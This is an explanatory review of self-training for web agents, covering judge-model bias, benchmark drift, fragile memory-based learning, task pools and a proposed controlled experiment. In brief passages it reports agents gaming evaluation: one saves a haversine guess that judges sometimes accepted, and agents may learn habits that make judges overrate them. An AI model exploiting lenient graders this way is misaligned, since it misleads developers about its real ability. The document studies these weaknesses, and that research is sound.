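The choice of judge can change a score as much as a new training method does. With GPT-4o as its model, WebJudge rated all six agents higher than people did, by 7.8 points on average. With o4-mini, the average gap was 3.8 points. The OSU NLP Group, which runs the benchmark's leaderboard, asks developers to use o4-mini. AgentTrek's judge, when it used GPT-4o, agreed with people on only 66.9% of attempts by three of the agents. A judge that rejected every attempt would have agreed with people slightly more often.

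Published scores can differ even for the same agent on the same test. Yang and colleagues list OpenAI's computer-use model at 58.3% on Online-Mind2Web. *RMSWeb* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training small web agents, cites the same earlier paper as Yang and colleagues but lists the model at 42.9%.

Live sites also change between tests, and Liu and colleagues warn that scores drift as a result. They therefore tested all their own models in the same period. They also dropped 55 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks as outdated and moved the dates in others, such as hotel bookings, into the future. Their browser settings triggered the Cambridge Dictionary site's bot defences, so they ran its 43 tasks separately with other settings. Yang and colleagues used a different edition of WebVoyager with 595 tasks.

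Site access can affect an agent's score more than skill does. Yang and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by their trained agent and attributed 51 to blocked access and other trouble with the site or browser, and 27 to faulty reasoning or overlooked requirements. They used a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs for their official scores. Switching to a better service could therefore raise an agent's score without any training.

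### What happens when researchers repeat the run

When an agent learns from its own attempts, its results have another source of random variation, because an early accident can influence everything it does later. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* measures this for ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, two methods that change only an agent's written memory, not its weights. Agent Workflow Memory saves step-by-step routines from successful attempts. The researchers ran both methods three times on WebArena, VisualWebArena (whose tasks involve images) and SCUBA (a test in customer management software). They supplied the true result of every attempt when the agent wrote its notes, so a model's mistakes in judging which attempts succeeded can't explain the results.

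On WebArena's 180 code-hosting tasks, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. Memory increased the spread in 10 of 12 groups of tasks with ReasoningBank, but in only seven with Agent Workflow Memory. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, so these counts suggest that memory makes scores more variable but don't establish it.

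ReasoningBank's average gain on WebArena was 1.5 points, which chance could explain (p = 0.23). Even that gain depended on the order of the tasks. Benchmarks list their tasks in a fixed order, and easier tasks tend to come first. In two of the sequences the researchers plotted, the agent without memory passed about 75% of the earliest tasks but fewer than 40% of those numbered above 150. When the researchers shuffled WebArena's tasks, the agent with ReasoningBank scored 4.5 points lower than the agent without memory.

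The researchers read the stored notes and found that vague tasks had produced bad lessons. In one WebArena task, a shopper who grinds their teeth asks to see something that could help. The agent was supposed to find a mouth guard in the shop, but it advised the shopper to see a dentist. After failing, it noted that it should gather details about the patient before giving medical guidance. Other notes recommended using a site's programming interface, which the agent couldn't reach from its browser, or asking the user for confirmation, although no user was present.

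An agent can also save a bad method and reuse it. When the map site failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated a distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. This occasionally produced an accepted answer, so the agent saved the method. The earlier in a run it saved the method, the more often it used it afterwards.

The researchers gave the model that writes the notes more information: the scoring criteria, error messages from the browser and a list of strategies to avoid. This raised the score by 2.9 points in one shuffled order and 1.1 in the other, or 31% of the points lost to shuffling. They don't know what accounts for the rest of the loss.

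These results don't show that agents with trained weights are equally fragile, and WebRL's success rate rose in all four runs, each with a different random seed. But training makes rewarded actions more likely, so a trick that worked by luck could spread in much the same way. Changing only the order of the tasks moved ReasoningBank's average effect by six points, which is some indirect evidence for using curricula.

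Gains can also disappear during a single run. Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, compared 32 students with four language agents that learn from experience, including ReasoningBank, again without training any weights on the games. The three games were Four in a Row, Othello on a small board, and a puzzle in which the player walls in a cat. Each has a tempting but often poor move. In Othello, beginners like to flip as many discs as possible, which can leave them with few good moves later. One of the measures is the average of

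P(a) − P(g)

where a is the player's move, g is the tempting one, and P rates a move against the alternatives using a solver, a search or a score for how well the cat is contained. The average should rise as a player learns.

The typical student improved within about ten games. All 12 students who played Four in a Row began to match the solver's choices more often, and 10 of the 11 Othello players made better decisions in critical positions. Guo and colleagues followed the agents for 128 games and found that they improved for short stretches, then often slipped back. The agents wrote down sensible principles, such as checking for threats, but didn't reliably apply them, and they sometimes miscalculated where a piece would land.

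Board games are very different from web browsing, but the finding is a good reason to report the score after every round. *WebGym* reports the peak score that each training run reached on the test tasks, which can be high because of a lucky measurement as well as a good agent.

### Are new tasks needed in every round?

Some of the best results for small open agents come from a task pool that never changed. Yang and colleagues' OpenWebRL-4B first imitated 412 attempts by Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model, and then practised on about 2,200 tasks with a version of GRPO:

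| Test | Untrained | After imitation | After GRPO | The larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 52.6% | 60.2% | 74.1% | 66.4% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 32.0% | 47.0% | 67.0% | 63.7% |
| DeepShop | 33.3% | 48.7% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

On all three tests, the gains from GRPO are too large for sampling error to explain. The agent's lead over the model it had imitated is large enough to rule out sampling error only on WebVoyager.

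The pool was fixed, but models had written many of its tasks. The pool came from WebGym, which merged ten existing collections. Nearly half of WebGym's starting tasks (128,499) came from the set that PAE's proposer had written for WebVoyager's sites. GPT-4o gave each task a rubric of grouped facts that the agent must establish. It then turned some of these groups into easier tasks, which make sense whenever the original task does. For example, one task is to find an upcoming concert by a pianist who won a prize at the Chopin Competition. One group of facts concerns the pianist and another the concert, so each can become a separate task.

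Yang and colleagues cut WebGym's 292,000 tasks to 2,200 by removing the smaller tasks derived from larger ones, near-duplicates, tasks on obscure or unstable sites, and tasks that overlapped with their tests. Removing the overlapping tasks was essential because WebGym's sources include all 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web, which the OSU NLP Group asks developers not to use for training.

Even with the fixed pool, training adapted to the agent in one way, by replacing any group of five attempts that all earned the same reward, much as a curriculum would leave out tasks that are too easy or too hard.

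The agent also didn't repeat its tasks often. It made about 54,000 attempts in total, or roughly 25 per task, in about five groups. In the ACuRL experiment where a fixed set of tasks stopped helping, the agent made about 14 groups of eight attempts at each task. A fixed pool may be enough if it is large compared with the amount of practice.

*WebGym* reports similar results from its own experiments. When its researchers sampled the relatively few harder tasks more often, the test score started to fall after about 36,000 attempts. They attribute this to overfitting on repeated tasks, and sampling evenly from the whole pool avoided it. Removing half of the subject areas lowered the peak score from 34.5% to 31.0%, even though enough tasks remained that the agent rarely saw one twice. That difference is just within sampling error.

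The fixed pool holds nearly 300,000 tasks and the agent makes only tens of thousands of attempts, so almost every task it tries is new. A proposer inside the training loop can therefore help only by matching its tasks to the agent's results.

Liu and colleagues reached a similar score without practice on live sites during reinforcement learning. They turned real search queries into tasks and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate GPT-5.1's successful attempts. They then used reinforcement learning on about 4,500 single decisions that the imitation-trained model tended to get wrong, rewarding it for choosing the same action as in a successful attempt. Averaged over three test runs, the model's score on Online-Mind2Web rose from 36.6% to 59.4% after imitation and to 66.4% after reinforcement learning. These scores came from WebJudge with GPT-4o, which graded more generously than human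 graders in Xue and colleagues' test, so the true figure may be several points lower.

### Why the systems can't be ranked

OpenWebRL's 67.0% is no proof that a fixed pool beats WebRL's renewed one. The systems differ in nearly everything else as well:

| System | Starting model | Practice tasks | Update | Judge in training | Result after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebRL | Llama-3.1-8B | 500 new ones per round | KL-constrained | Trained 8B model | 20.6% → 42.4%, WebArena-Lite |
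| PAE | LLaVA-1.6 7B | Fixed, 100,000 | Rejection fine-tuning | Claude 3 Sonnet | 14.9% → 22.3%, WebVoyager |
| *WebGym* | Qwen3-VL-8B | Fixed, 292,000 | Rejection fine-tuning | GPT-4o with rubrics | 26.2% → 42.9%, its own test |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B | Fixed, 2,200 | GRPO | GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 67.0%, Online-Mind2Web |

The starting model makes a large difference. Before any training, Qwen3-VL-4B scored more than twice as high on WebVoyager as PAE's 7B agent did after self-training, though the two were tested on slightly different editions of the benchmark.

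The update method matters too. Yang and colleagues trained the same starting agent with GRPO and, separately, with rejection fine-tuning. Excluding tasks cut short by a site or browser failure, its success rate climbed to over 50% with GRPO but fell steadily to below 30% with rejection fine-tuning. This is one of the few published cases of an agent getting worse while training on live websites. The rejection fine-tuning run also didn't replace uninformative groups of attempts with new ones, so the update method may not explain the whole gap.

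Details of the set-up can affect the score more than reinforcement learning does. When Yang and colleagues removed the agent's earlier reasoning from its input, its score on Online-Mind2Web fell by 23.7 points, more than GRPO had added. An agent first trained on 1,900 less carefully selected demonstrations soon stopped improving and finished behind the one first trained on 412.

Judging also differs. GPT-4.1 scored OpenWebRL's practice attempts from the agent's answer, its record of actions and three recent screenshots. Its verdicts for a typical run cost about $545, or 1.3 cents each. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller judge to replace it, which removes this expense. With that judge instead of GPT-4.1, the final agent scored 5.2 points lower on WebVoyager and 4.7 points higher on DeepShop, which shows how much two similar training runs can differ.

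Yang and colleagues used AgentTrek's judging method with o4-mini for the final scores on Online-Mind2Web. Xue and colleagues found this method unreliable with GPT-4o but didn't report a test of it with o4-mini. The 20-point gain is more trustworthy than the final score of 67.0%, since the same judge scored the agent before and after training. Using different models as judges in training and testing also avoids a weakness of PAE's main experiment, where Claude was the judge in both. However, an agent may still learn habits that lead many judges to overrate it.

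### Where web agents stand now

The best published scores are far above those of the small research models. Müller, a co-founder of Browser Use, reports in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research* that the company's system scored 97% on Online-Mind2Web. In Xue and colleagues' study, human graders scored an earlier Browser Use agent at 30.0%. Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* puts the company's system first, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 93.0% and a system that uses Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.5%. OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models in autumn 2026.

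Web agents have clearly improved a great deal, but the ranking of the top agents is uncertain. Steel.dev warns on its *Online-Mind2Web* page that scores can depend heavily on whether people, WebJudge or a custom judge did the scoring. The four-point gap between first and second place is smaller than WebJudge's error rate in its original test. Princeton's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard has stopped adding new models while its maintainers work on measuring reliability. Agents also have plenty of room to improve on harder tests. The best agents that Steel.dev lists complete 51.9% of the tasks on a benchmark that Stanford's Shah Lab built with Stanford Healthcare.

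Outsiders can't tell how much self-made tasks contributed to the leading scores. Yang and colleagues note that the strongest agents are mostly proprietary, with closed training data and methods. They report that the weights, data and code of UI-TARS-2, a computer-use agent, are all unreleased, and that Microsoft released the weights of Fara-7B but not the data. More is public about some research work, such as the simulated services that Awadallah and colleagues built for Fara-7B's successor. Developers of commercial agents could help by stating even just how many practice tasks a model wrote and whether they replaced those tasks during training.

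### An experiment that would isolate the loop

A fair test would change only the supply of tasks. Every version would start from the same imitation-trained agent and use the same proposer, task filter, update and judge. Every version would also have the same computing budget, including the cost of writing tasks and measuring their difficulty. Three versions would separate the possible benefits:

- In the fixed version, the proposer writes 2,000 tasks before training and none afterwards.
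- In the second, it writes new tasks every round without seeing the agent's results.
- In the third, it writes the same number of new tasks every round and does see the results.

Any advantage of the second version over the first would come simply from having new tasks, and any advantage of the third over the second would come from adapting those tasks to the agent. All three should discard groups in which every attempt gets the same reward, so that the version with fixed tasks can also concentrate on tasks of suitable difficulty.

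ACuRL made this kind of comparison, but only on one desktop program, LibreOffice Impress, with 107 test tasks. A web version could use rebuilt sites with databases, so that every attempt starts from the same state and ground-truth checks determine the final scores. With 1,000 test tasks, a gap of about 4.4 points between two agents scoring near 50% would be distinguishable from sampling error, and comparing the agents task by task could detect a smaller gap.

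Each version would also need several training runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, five runs per version would reduce the standard error this variation adds to the difference between versions to about 1.3 points. Yang and colleagues' main training run took about 300 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips. Fifteen such runs would take about 4,500 hours and cost about $8,200 in fees for GPT-4.1's verdicts. Using the smaller judge would avoid those fees.

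The fixed version should also run with a pool of 20,000 tasks. If training on this larger pool worked as well as training on the renewed ones, developers could write their tasks once, check them thoroughly and train without the proposer.
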